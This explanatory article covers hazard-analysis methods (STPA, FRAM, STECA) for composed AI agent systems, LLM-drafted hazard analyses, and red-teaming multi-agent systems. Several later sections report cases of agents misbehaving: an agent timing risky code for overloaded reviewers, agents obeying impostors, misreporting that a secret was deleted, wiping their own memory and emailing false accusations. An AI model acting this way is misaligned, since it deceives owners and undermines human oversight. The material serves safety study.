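Google has applied STPA to its own software for several years, and its engineers describe the work in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article. The main example is a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service seems to be using less than its share. In 2021, the program received wrong figures for an important service and calculated a quota well below what the service needed. It held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but no one received a warning. The reduced quota then took effect and caused a major outage.

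The program did what its designers intended, and the problems were in the feedback. The usage figures were wrong, and the people who could have stopped the change received no warning. Google engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated new quotas and less to the data it used. They report finding the same pattern as they analyse more systems.

According to the article, each analysis takes engineer-weeks, and the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios in total. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus) mentions work on dozens of critical systems over five years. This is good evidence that STPA is practical for complex software. It is weaker evidence of coverage, because Google's engineers do not report how many scenarios would have caused an outage or what another method would have found. The quota example also concerns an outage that had already happened,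 and a cause is much easier to find when the result is known.

STPA takes skill to apply. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes and that choosing the right level of detail was hard to teach in two days. A later three-day workshop covered every step, but only about half of those who registered attended, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems. Google is adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software, according to *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of a Google podcast.

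Talent alone may not be enough either. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded analysis that disappointed its sponsor even though the team was very talented. A company that assigns STPA to whichever engineer is free can't count on matching Google's results.

### Agents with nobody in charge

The refund desk has a fairly clear hierarchy, but many composed systems don't. Leveson and Thomas allow the diagram to include controllers at the same level that communicate with each other, but STPA's third step still considers one command at a time. Johnson (2017) argues in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* that existing safety methods give limited guidance on decision-makers who depend on one another, and extends STPA to cover coordination.

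Suppose the shop adds a credit agent, which issues refunds as store credit. It works alongside the payment agent, and neither directs the other. A customer is owed $200.

| | Credit agent issues $200 | Credit agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment agent pays $200 | The customer gets $400 (H-2) | Correct |
| Payment agent does nothing | Correct | The customer gets nothing (H-3) |

Each agent's action is safe or unsafe depending on what the other agent does. An analyst using ordinary STPA could write "pays when the credit agent has already issued credit", but only if they thought of the credit agent while examining the payment agent.

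Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a 2024 MIT thesis, makes the search systematic by looking for unsafe combinations of commands. With n commands that controllers can either give or withhold, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten commands already produce 1,024. Kopeikin uses an algorithm that works at a more abstract level to keep the number manageable. His method, STPA-Teaming, looks for four problems of authority, which could appear at the refund desk like this:

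- Gap: each agent leaves the refund to the other, and the customer gets nothing.
- Overlap: both agents refund the customer.
- Transfer: an employee goes home with an approval request still open, and the next employee does not know about it.
- Mismatch: the policy agent treats a comment from the audit agent as an order.

The diffusion of responsibility reported in *Aligning AI Teams* resembles a gap, which may be why naming a safety lead helped. Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on crewed and uncrewed aircraft that work together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is encouraging, but it is one case, and a second analysis with any method might have found something new.

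Analysts can also adapt the control structure without using the full method. They can treat any message that changes another agent's behaviour as a control action, whatever the agents' official roles. Two agents that negotiate a delivery date then count as controllers of each other. If the first agent accepts a date only because it believes the second has checked the stock, the analyst can record that belief in the first agent's process model.

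Beliefs about other agents deserve a list of their own. At the refund desk, it might look like this.

| Who holds the belief | Belief | When it is false | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy agent | The intake agent would have mentioned any condition | The summary leaves one out | H-2 |
| Payment agent | The policy agent considered the whole order | It considered one item at a time | H-1 |
| Employee | The payment agent reports every refund above $500 | It reports only single payments above $500 | H-1 |
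| Every agent | The notes store will recover if I try again | All the others are retrying too | H-3 |

The team can ask what would correct each belief. Thomas writes that a process model can go wrong if it keeps its starting value, changes because of bad information, changes too late, or stops updating too soon. The policy agent's belief that the customer has returned the headphones is probably a starting value. A summary that doesn't mention the return gives the agent no reason to change that belief, so the intake agent should have to state whether the goods have arrived.

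Two controllers can also give the same agent conflicting commands. Suppose an employee rejects a $700 refund, the customer writes again, and the policy agent approves the new request as two payments of $350. The payment agent now has a rejection from a person and two approvals from an agent. The diagram makes this conflict easy to spot because two arrows point at the payment agent, but it doesn't show which command the agent should follow. The shop needs a rule, such as "A human rejection applies to the whole order until a human withdraws it."

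### Control that the diagram leaves out

A control structure contains only the links that somebody planned or noticed. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent directed hundreds of others, which made it a controller in STPA's terms, but a control structure would have missed it.

STPA can still help if the team adds links that might form to its control diagram. Wherever more than one agent can write, the team can draw a possible control action and ask what would happen if an agent treated the text there as an order. At the refund desk, the team would ask what the payment agent would do with a note that says "approved by the manager". A sensible constraint is that the payment tool accepts approvals only from the employee's own account. This approach works only if the team knows every place that agents can write to.

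The diagram can also hide shared causes. Leveson and Thomas explain that a control structure shows functions, not physical parts. The policy agent and the audit agent therefore appear as separate boxes even though they run on the same model. Writing the underlying model's name and version in each box would make the connection easier to see, as would showing the vendor as a controller of both agents.

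### Agents that change after the analysis

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to systems that change their own behaviour while running. Diemert and Weber separate the part that does the work from the part that makes the changes, and look for hazards in both. Earlier methods for such systems mostly looked for hazards only in the first part. They also sort changes into four types by how a team can show that the changes are safe.

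| Type | What changes | Refund desk example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that affects safety | The intake agent changes the tone of its greetings |
| I | The system picks from options that are safe in all conditions | The payment tool switches between two bank connections that both enforce the limit |
| II | The system picks from known options that are safe only in some conditions | The payment tool uses a saved copy of order totals, which is safe only if the copy is current |
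| III | The options are unknown in advance, or nobody can show in advance that they are safe | An agent rewrites its own instructions after each case |

An analysis done before the system runs can cover types 0 and I. For type II, the system also has to check the conditions before each change. Type III requires a new safety assessment during operation. This is difficult for language-model agents because nobody can list all the instructions an agent might write for itself. The simplest solution for the refund desk is to forbid type III changes to anything that affects payments.

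Diemert and Weber also treat knowledge shared among the parts of such a system as a shared process model. At the refund desk, this is the notes store. One wrong delivery date in the store can give all four agents the same false belief, even if they run on different models. The store therefore adds a second common cause to the diagram.

Diemert and Weber applied their method to three systems from published research. This shows that analysts can use the method, but not how many hazards it misses. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, proposes a safety supervisor, derived from STPA and still in development, that would run alongside Amazon's robots during operation. The payment tool's running total does a similar job for agents on a small scale, because it enforces the limit no matter how the agents' behaviour changes.

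### The missing estimate of likelihood

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities. An analyst can rank them by the losses they lead to, but one who finds 200 scenarios may have little idea which ones will happen this month. Leveson and Thomas defend leaving out probabilities. They argue that a failure probability makes sense only if failures follow a stable random pattern, and that those of software and people do not.

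The argument is weaker for stochastic agents than for ordinary software, because a team can run one version of an agent repeatedly and get at least a rough failure rate. The team could therefore use STPA to find the scenarios and repeated runs to estimate how often each occurs.

How often split refunds occur depends mainly on how often customers return several expensive items from one order and how often the intake agent files them separately. The shop could look up the first figure in its order records and measure the second by testing. Running the payment agent a thousand times would reveal little, because once the intake agent files two requests for $450, the design lets both through whenever the agents follow their instructions.

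## FRAM and failures in which no component breaks

Analysts using STPA look for commands that are unsafe in some context, but some problems are not caused by any single command. Every activity varies a little from day to day, and these variations, each small enough to accept, cause losses only when several coincide. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) helps analysts look for such combinations.

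Hollnagel, who invented FRAM, argues in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2018) that work goes right and wrong for much the same reasons. Instructions never cover everything, and time and information run short, so people make approximate adjustments that are usually good enough. *Where the rubber meets the road* (2015), which applies FRAM to clinical guidelines, adds that people call an adjustment "correct" or an "error" only once they know how it turned out. Occasionally the variations in several activities reinforce one another. Hollnagel compares this to resonance, in which small pushes at the right frequency can make a structure swing violently.

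### Functions and their six aspects

A FRAM analysis has four steps. Analysts first describe the system's functions, which are the activities needed to get the work done. They then work out how the output of each function can vary, look for variations that could reinforce one another, and recommend ways to monitor or manage them.

Each function has up to six aspects. For the policy agent's function, "decide whether a refund is due", they might be as follows.

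| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The intake agent's summary |
| Output | The result | An approval or refusal |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The order exists in the shop's records |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while running | Access to the notes store |
| Control | What guides it | The refund rules |
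| Time | Limits on when or how long it runs | A reply within one day |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is another aspect of the other, such as its input or a resource it needs. For example, the intake agent's summary couples its work to the policy agent's. Everything a function needs has to be the output of some other function, and this rule exposes activities that nobody thought to mention. In Hollnagel's example of making cup noodles, the two or three minutes of waiting had no source until he added the function "read the instructions". At the refund desk, the refund rules need a source, so the analyst has to add a function for writing and updating them.

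The model could grow forever this way, so analysts treat some functions as background, meaning they assume those functions stay constant during the period under study. If a background function's output could vary, analysts move the function to the foreground and describe it in full.

The simplest way to describe variation is by timing (too early, on time, too late or never) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). These words resemble HAZOP's guide words, and *The Full Set* (Slater, 2025) describes FRAM as extending HAZOP's logic from equipment to people and organisations. But a HAZOP team would have little reason to record an "acceptable" output. In FRAM, that rating means the next function must adjust to the output before using it, and the adjustment may make that function's own output vary more. A function can also absorb variation, as the policy agent would if it asked customers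 more questions whenever summaries had less detail.

### A busy month at the refund desk

Suppose the shop has improved its audit, so the audit agent now reads customers' original messages and checks a sample of approvals before refunds are paid. Then a sale brings in a third more refund requests. The intake agent has a fixed processing budget, so it writes slightly shorter summaries. The policy agent sees fewer unclear details to ask customers about, so it approves refunds slightly faster. The audit agent checks the same number of approvals as before, which is now a smaller share.

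| | Normal month | Busy month |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that leave out a customer's condition | 2% | 3% |
| Omissions that the policy agent catches by asking the customer | 50% | 40% |
| Approvals that the audit agent checks | 40% | 30% |
| Early payments per 1,000 requests with a condition | 6 | 12.6 |

If the audit agent catches every omission in the approvals it checks, the three changes together more than double the rate of early payments. Any one of them alone would have raised it to 9 at most. Each early payment still begins with a lost condition, which an FMEA would list, but no row of the FMEA would explain why the rate more than doubled.

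The percentages are invented, and the arithmetic isn't part of FRAM. *Strengths & Weaknesses*, a page on the method's website, describes FRAM as qualitative, with no standard way to include numbers, and as a source of clues rather than answers. An analyst who had already thought of this combination could calculate its effect without FRAM, but the method is useful because it prompts the analyst to ask which functions change when the shop gets busy. One remedy would be for the audit agent to check a fixed share of approvals instead of a fixed number.

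Hollnagel wants analysts to describe how people actually work, which often differs from the official procedure. He recommends interviewing workers about things like how time pressure affects them and what they do when information is missing. Interviewing an agent would be a poor substitute, because its account of its habits may not match its behaviour. But a system of agents can log every summary, question and audit, which is a better record of actual work than most human workplaces have. The shop could plot the three rates each week to see whether they worsen together.

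### Three methods applied to one coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used FRAM, STPA and a related method, STECA, to study how a company could lose control of an AI coding agent that it develops and deploys internally. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably constrain, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They did not use FMEA because it examines components one by one, or HAZOP because it needs a clear design intent.

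The company is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from AI developers' safety policies and risk reports, legislation and published research. They assumed it already had monitoring, human code review, security controls and restricted environments for at least some agents.

*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015) introduced STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) for systems that exist only as a plan. Analysts read a concept of operations, a document describing how people intend to run the system, and work out from each passage who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They then check whether someone is responsible for each safety requirement, whether every control loop is complete, and whether controllers could contradict one another.

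Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, applied the method to a planned US air traffic system. The plan required air traffic controllers to keep aircraft apart and on agreed paths, but they cannot do both if an agreed path would bring two aircraft too close together. Fleming and Leveson derived the requirement that keeping aircraft apart comes first. An earlier conventional analysis of the same plan had given only "human error" as the cause of a hazard involving controllers.

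AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. Using STECA, they then found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The sources did not identify who maintains the rules on what the agent can access, who can pause a model already in use, who assesses catastrophic risk, or who reports incidents to the regulator. The sources described sandboxes and limits on commands but not who writes the policies behind them. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these gaps are in public documents and that the companies may have filled them internally.

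They also report that a named executive can expand deployment before an audit is complete, while nobody has the matching power to reduce it. That finding looks overstated, because their table of controls lets the same executive restrict deployment. A clearer gap is that nobody has the authority to pause a model after its release.

The STPA covered a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. It produced about 250 detailed scenarios, which the researchers condensed into 35 types. Many involve a control that acts too late. For example, the safety team stops the agent only after it has done harm, because an alert arrived late or the company's decision procedure was slow.

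In FRAM, Hollnagel treats technology as stable unless there is reason to believe otherwise, and expects people to vary often and widely. Carlucci and colleagues first had to override the assumption about technology. They modeled the agent as varying like a person, but noted that it works at machine speed and isn't accountable to colleagues as a person is. They suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither ordinary technology nor human.

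Their model has four foreground functions: a developer uses the agent, the agent writes and runs code, the company reviews and integrates the code, and a monitoring team examines the agent's activity. Setting policies and providing computing infrastructure are background functions. Most of the variation combines in the decision to integrate code, which depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules, and a risk score from the monitoring team. The team examines a session only after it ends, so its score may arrive when the code is already in use.

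### Four ways that working controls weaken

From this model, Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns in which controls weaken although each works as designed.

Correlated drift develops over weeks or months. Staff grant another exception to the agent's permissions, remove a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, or leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and loosen control. Safeguards meant to back one another up then miss the same problems, which makes this drift a slow form of common-cause failure. The researchers had to model policy-setting as a foreground function to analyse it, because FRAM assumes that background functions don't vary.

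Replacing a model can create a similar gap overnight, because the new model behaves differently and the company tuned its monitoring to the old one. At the refund desk, the policy agent might ask customers a question whenever the intake agent's summary sounds unsure. If an upgrade made the intake agent sound more confident, the policy agent would ask fewer questions, even if the summaries were no more accurate.

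Codebase saturation is a feedback loop. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, so its earlier work gradually becomes the standard for its later work. If it tends to leave out a security check, the tests and documentation it writes may treat the omission as normal, even though the tests are supposed to catch its mistakes. The refund desk could develop the same problem through its notes store if the policy agent consulted its old decisions and treated its own 30-day miscount as precedent.

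In the fourth pattern, the agent's explanation influences the person reviewing its code. A reviewer who has just read that a permission check was redundant may confirm that the agent removed it cleanly, without asking whether the check was needed. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as rushed ones, but they have no measurements of the effect. This is probably the easiest pattern to test. A company could plant the same defects in code for two groups of reviewers, show only one group the agent's explanations, and compare how many defects each group finds.

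The researchers discarded two other patterns. In one, data leaked through side effects of the agent's work, which was unrealistic given the security controls they had assumed. In the other, the control software deteriorated, which was an ordinary software quality problem.

### How much the comparison supports

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the methods complement one another, and the findings do differ in kind. With STECA they found missing responsibilities, with STPA they found controls that could fail to prevent harm, and with FRAM they found ways that ordinary use could weaken controls. They ran the methods in parallel but suggest using them in that order in future.

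The paper links every FRAM pattern to hazards on the STPA list, so the division between the two methods is not strict. A model swap causes safeguards not to match the model's abilities, and saturation causes the system under evaluation to influence the evaluation criteria. Both hazards were already on the list. The STPA scenarios also included people who trust the agent too much and people who get used to warning signs. FRAM therefore mostly explained how known hazards could develop gradually. This helps in choosing what to monitor, but it is weaker evidence that FRAM finds hazards that STPA misses.

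Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different models and list different hazards. They used language models to help identify couplings and suggest patterns, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. They did not rank the hazards, because public sources contain too little data on how often each occurs or how much harm it does.

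The most serious limitation is that nobody checked whether the four patterns occur in a real company. FRAM is for studying actual work, but public documents mostly describe intended work. The researchers recommend that developers track figures such as monitoring coverage, the delay between an alert and a response, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of permission exceptions. Developers would publish summaries and give an auditor the full data in confidence. The idea of correlated drift would gain support if exceptions accumulated in the same months that reviews became hastier and monitoring coverage fell, and would lose some support if the figures moved independently.

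FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions, a problem that more data would not solve. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if an agent acts strategically, although none of the four patterns requires an agent to do so. For example, an agent could save a risky change for a week when reviewers were overloaded, making an otherwise unlikely combination of circumstances likely. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trying to work out how their scorer judged them, so a company can't take FRAM's assumption for granted.

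## Language models as hazard analysts

The desk methods take a lot of work, and a single model update can make the results outdated. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Many teams therefore want a language model to write the first draft. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report that they generated about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. At five minutes a row, a human team would need about 17 hours.

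The quality of the drafts is harder to judge, because most studies count how many of a model's rows people accept, and few count the hazards the model missed.

### How the work is divided

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, warns in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that when a chatbot is simply asked to list hazards, its answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace. Most tools therefore have a model propose rows, ordinary software check their format and links, and a person accept, edit or reject them.

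*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that does this for STPA. The model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. Software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The refund desk's four control actions produce 16 slots. The tool then runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague wording, unverified safety standards and missing links. If a check finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until an engineer fixes it or records a reason for overriding the check.

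The slots stop the model from skipping anything in the control structure, but the model drew that structure itself. If it left out the notes store, there would be no slots for reading and writing notes, and the draft could still pass every check. The link check can confirm that a row points to a hazard, but not that the command in the row could cause it.

### What the early studies measured

Diemert and Weber (2023) ran one of the first experiments in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*. They described three increasingly complex versions of a water heater to ChatGPT and asked 78 questions, such as whether switching on the heater too early could make the water hotter than 90°C. Of the answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, but the share of words they labelled incorrect rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 17% for the second and 36% for the most complex.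 One answer included the false claim that the valve letting water into the tank does not affect the temperature of the water coming out.

Those error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The experiment also didn't test whether the model could propose hazards, because Diemert and Weber chose every question. But they found that reading the model's explanations, even wrong ones, often gave them new ideas.

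Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a human-drawn control structure for an aircraft's brakes, taken from the *STPA Handbook*, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

The result for loss scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The prompt also listed hazards from other systems, including a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the scenarios concerned such hazards. In one, a satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, although a satellite fault is irrelevant to an analysis of aircraft brakes. They seem to have judged whether each row was plausible rather than relevant, which is an easy mistake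 to make when approving a long list.

The framework also stores losses, hazards and scenarios as linked objects in code, so engineers can look up what depends on a part that has changed. When GPT-4o checked 75 pairs of hazards and losses, it found every link in the handbook. It also proposed extra ones, and only half of its links for a radiation therapy machine were in the handbook. At least one of the extra links seems to belong there. The handbook is public, so these examples may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

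*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) applies STPA to the analysis tool itself. The hazards include an unlogged model call and a system description tampered with to steer the analysis. The researchers wrote 21 principles for the content of an analysis and derived 8 more for running the tool safely. They then had models analyse the tool from its description and searched the results for keywords that matched the principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 content principles and all 8 safety principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together covered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8.

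This is weak evidence of completeness, because the researchers wrote both the principles and the keyword lists, and no safety engineers analysed the same tool for comparison. Longer texts also tend to score higher on keyword counts. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 227 words to 490 without adding any components, the number of principles covered rose from 3 to all 8.

Four models given the same instructions each listed between 48 and 248 unsafe control actions. Without an independent list of hazards, nobody can tell whether the shortest analysis missed many hazards or the longest was mostly padding.

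### Comparisons with human experts

A full comparison would count both the hazards that experts identified but a model missed and the false hazards the model added. The 2026 studies do this only partly.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4o, write complete worksheets from one plant diagram. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning is right. If the same rates applied to Liang and Sin's 200 rows, engineers would have to find and reject about 126 to 162 of them.

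In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from car industry safety analyses. In each case, a malfunction makes the car produce unintended drive force. The models had to describe what could happen in a given traffic situation and rate the risk. Most were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best score for explaining how the malfunction would lead to an accident in that situation was 0.20 out of 1.

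The models also did badly at rating risk. The best macro-F1 score, which gives every risk class equal weight, was 0.261 out of 1. Asking models to write out their reasoning raised the share of cases they wrongly put in the lowest class from 14.9% to 41.0%. This error is dangerous because the lowest class requires no special safety measures. A few simple rules based on facts such as speed and weather did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

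Wu and colleagues found that models often left out important details, such as a bend or a slippery road. But in their main example, the expert's answer includes a downhill road that isn't in the scenario as printed, so some scores may be low because the models weren't given that information. The models also started from a known malfunction, so the results don't show how many hazards they would miss when starting from a design. Stronger models have been released since the study.

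*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) reports a problem that matters more for interaction failures. ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA and FRAM without help, and neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers. An analyst with these weaknesses could easily miss the split refund.

### When the analyst and the agents share a model

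Suppose the shop drafts the hazard analysis with the same model that runs its policy and audit agents. That model tends to count the 30 days from the order date. If it interprets the refund rule the same way while drafting, it will classify the policy agent's decisions as correct and won't list the miscount. The analysis will then omit the kind of shared failure that the beta-factor calculation is meant to account for.

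A language model may be able to identify errors that it would make itself, because listing possible errors is a different task from avoiding them. A model that counts from the wrong date when it processes a refund might still list that error when someone asks what could go wrong. If the diagram shows that two agents run on the same model, the analyst model can also point that out without knowing which error they share.

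Nobody seems to have measured how often shared blind spots affect hazard analysis. Researchers could test this directly by building small systems of agents, some on one model and some on another, and running cases with known answers to find each system's errors. Each model would then draft a hazard analysis of every system. If shared blind spots matter, each model should miss more errors in the systems built on itself. Using both models in both roles would keep researchers from mistaking a difference in the models' general skill at analysis for an effect of shared blind spots.

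The closest evidence comes from models that grade other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these judges accept wrong answers they would also have given. They therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider.

Wu and colleagues found less cause for concern. They had a Qwen model and GPT-5.5 each score answers from two other Qwen models, and the two judges' scores correlated almost equally well with experts' ratings. But a correlation would not show whether the Qwen judge had raised its scores for all the Qwen answers by the same amount. The judges also had an expert's answer for comparison, which a hazard analyst does not have.

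### Using a different model

The obvious remedy is to have a model from another family draft or review the analysis. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

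GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring program may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it matched findings against Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 first-round reviews were in English.

Changing vendors may not help much here either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the researchers estimate the number of independent judges they are worth as

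n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The three leading models were worth about 1.4. A mix of six leading models and five weaker open-weight ones was worth about 3.8, because strong and weak models shared few errors. But the mix was slightly less accurate by majority vote than the three (91.5% against 93.3%).

For a hazard analysis, though, it is safer to keep every hazard from every draft and have people remove the false ones than to take a majority vote. A vote would delete a hazard that only one model listed, even if it is real and the other models tend to miss it. Keeping every hazard could make a weaker model worth including, although people would have more false rows to check.

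### Drafting independently

Producing several drafts helps only if they differ. In three runs of the tool from *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the same number of unsafe control actions and covered the same number of principles each time, so repeating a draft with the same settings may add nothing. Asking for a second review in the same session may be worse than starting a new one. In Song's experiment, a second review in the same session scored 21.7% on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false findings, compared with 28.6% for a review in a new session.

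A new session can find errors in earlier work even when the model stays the same. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate sessions of Anthropic's Fable 5 audited the work of a lead analyst from the same model family, and one audit disproved the analyst's central claim before the main experiment. The researchers still worried that the auditors and the analyst might miss the same problems, so they repeated two main analyses with GLM-5.2, a model from another family.

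Someone then has to merge the drafts and decide which differently worded rows describe the same hazard. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* originally compared labels and reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same controllers. Its later method, which compares words, still finds far fewer matches than a comparison by meaning.

People should arguably write their own draft before they see the model's. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reviewers of a ready-made draft spend their time checking its rows, have trouble thinking outside its categories, and doubt any hazard it doesn't list. Managers may also give them less time. Let h be the share of hazards a person would find alone, a the share the model finds, and r the fraction of the person's ability that survives reading the draft. Together they find

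a + (1 − a)rh.

With h = 0.85, a = 0.65 and r = 0.10, the result is 68%, below the 85% the person would have found alone. If the person works first and the model then suggests additions, Siddique's formula gives 90%.

Siddique chose these values for illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on r. Reviewing a draft is better than working alone once r exceeds about 0.67, but nobody has measured r for safety engineers. The best evidence Siddique cites comes from another field. In an experiment with 758 consultants, AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Having the person write a list first is more cautious, because the model can then only add to it, but this saves much less labour.

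### Drawing the system by hand

A third remedy is for people to draw the system and for the model to fill in only the rows. Raeisdanaei and colleagues' results give this some support. The unsafe control actions had to refer to commands in the human-drawn diagram, and all of them concerned the aircraft's brakes. The loss scenarios did not have to, and 22 of the 50 concerned hazards from other systems. In an earlier study that Siddique cites, about half of GPT-4's unsafe control actions needed correction. That study gave GPT-4 only one control action at a time, but GPT-4 was also an older model, so the diagram may not explain the improvement.

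If engineers also label each component in the diagram with the model and data stores it uses, ordinary code can create a row for anything that two or more components share, regardless of which language model drafts the other rows. None of these studies tested such a rule, but it would be easy to add.

Someone still has to work out which mistake the policy and audit agents share, and a drafting model that makes the same mistake could leave it out. The shop can check by giving both agents an order that arrived 10 days after purchase and a refund request made 35 days after purchase. The customer is owed the refund because the request came 25 days after delivery, so if both agents refuse it, the shop has found that they are counting from purchase instead of delivery.

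## Red-teaming whole systems of agents

Giving the policy and audit agents a case with a known answer tests for a problem that someone already suspects. A red team also looks for unsuspected failures by trying to make the running system fail.

When the target is a single model, testers mostly send prompts and judge the replies. A composed system gives them more to attack. At the refund desk, they would also test:

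- channels: whether a customer's wording can reach the payment agent through the intake agent's summary
- shared memory: whether a note about one customer can change the decision on another
- permissions: whether the agents can jointly do something that none of them may do alone
- trust: whether the payment agent obeys any text that looks like a policy decision

Attacks designed for single agents may not reach these weaknesses. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, found such attacks far less effective against multi-agent systems, where some agents never deal with the user directly. Attacker models they trained to target these systems did substantially better. A system that withstands a standard set of single-agent attacks may therefore still have weaknesses that those attacks didn't reach.

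### From scope to classification

A test of the refund desk could go like this:

1. Set the scope. The team lists the hazards it cares about, makes a copy of the system with fake money and invented customers, and gives one person the means to stop the test.
2. Assign roles. Some testers play dishonest customers, while others play honest customers or the employee who approves large refunds. One person only watches the ledger and the notes store.
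3. Log everything. The log needs every message, tool call and change to the notes, the versions of the models and prompts, and the testers' own actions, including attempts that failed.
4. Reproduce each finding. The team restores the starting state, repeats the steps and counts how often the failure returns.
5. Classify it. The team removes agents and people one at a time to find the smallest set-up that still fails.

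If the policy agent approves an early refund, for example, the team can give it the customer's full message instead of the summary. If the agent then refuses, the failure depends on the handover. If it still approves, a test of the policy agent alone would have found the problem.

Teams should check findings before they classify them, because automatic scoring can be badly wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful attacks, but most were actually refusals that quoted the harmful request. It estimates that common phrase-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes but also about 30% of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, such a scorer flags 45 of them along with 285 harmless replies, so only 14% of the replies it flags are real successes.

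### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of six agents in a live laboratory in February 2026. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory, files and a chat service that they shared with people and other agents. They could also run any command on their own virtual machines and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some making friendly requests and others trying to break them. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches.

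Many of the failures concerned whom an agent should obey. One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Another refused to reveal a social security number but sent the whole email that contained it. The agent that disclosed the 124 emails also agreed to keep an outsider's secret and wiped its own email set-up to protect it. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

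Outsiders also got agents to accept false authority. One agent recognised an impostor in a channel where it had already refused that person, but accepted the same false identity in a new private channel. It then deleted its memory and instruction files. The same agent agreed to keep a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit. Following those rules, it removed people from the chat server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. An outsider posing as its owner later got it to send its whole contact list an email falsely accusing someone.

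Emotional pressure worked on the agent too. It had named a researcher in a public post without asking, and the researcher rejected each of its apologies as inadequate until it agreed to leave the server. It also stopped answering other people.

Some failures were more mundane. Agents started background programs with no end condition, and about ten emails with large attachments overloaded a mail server. The provider of one agent's model cut short the agent's replies on politically sensitive subjects.

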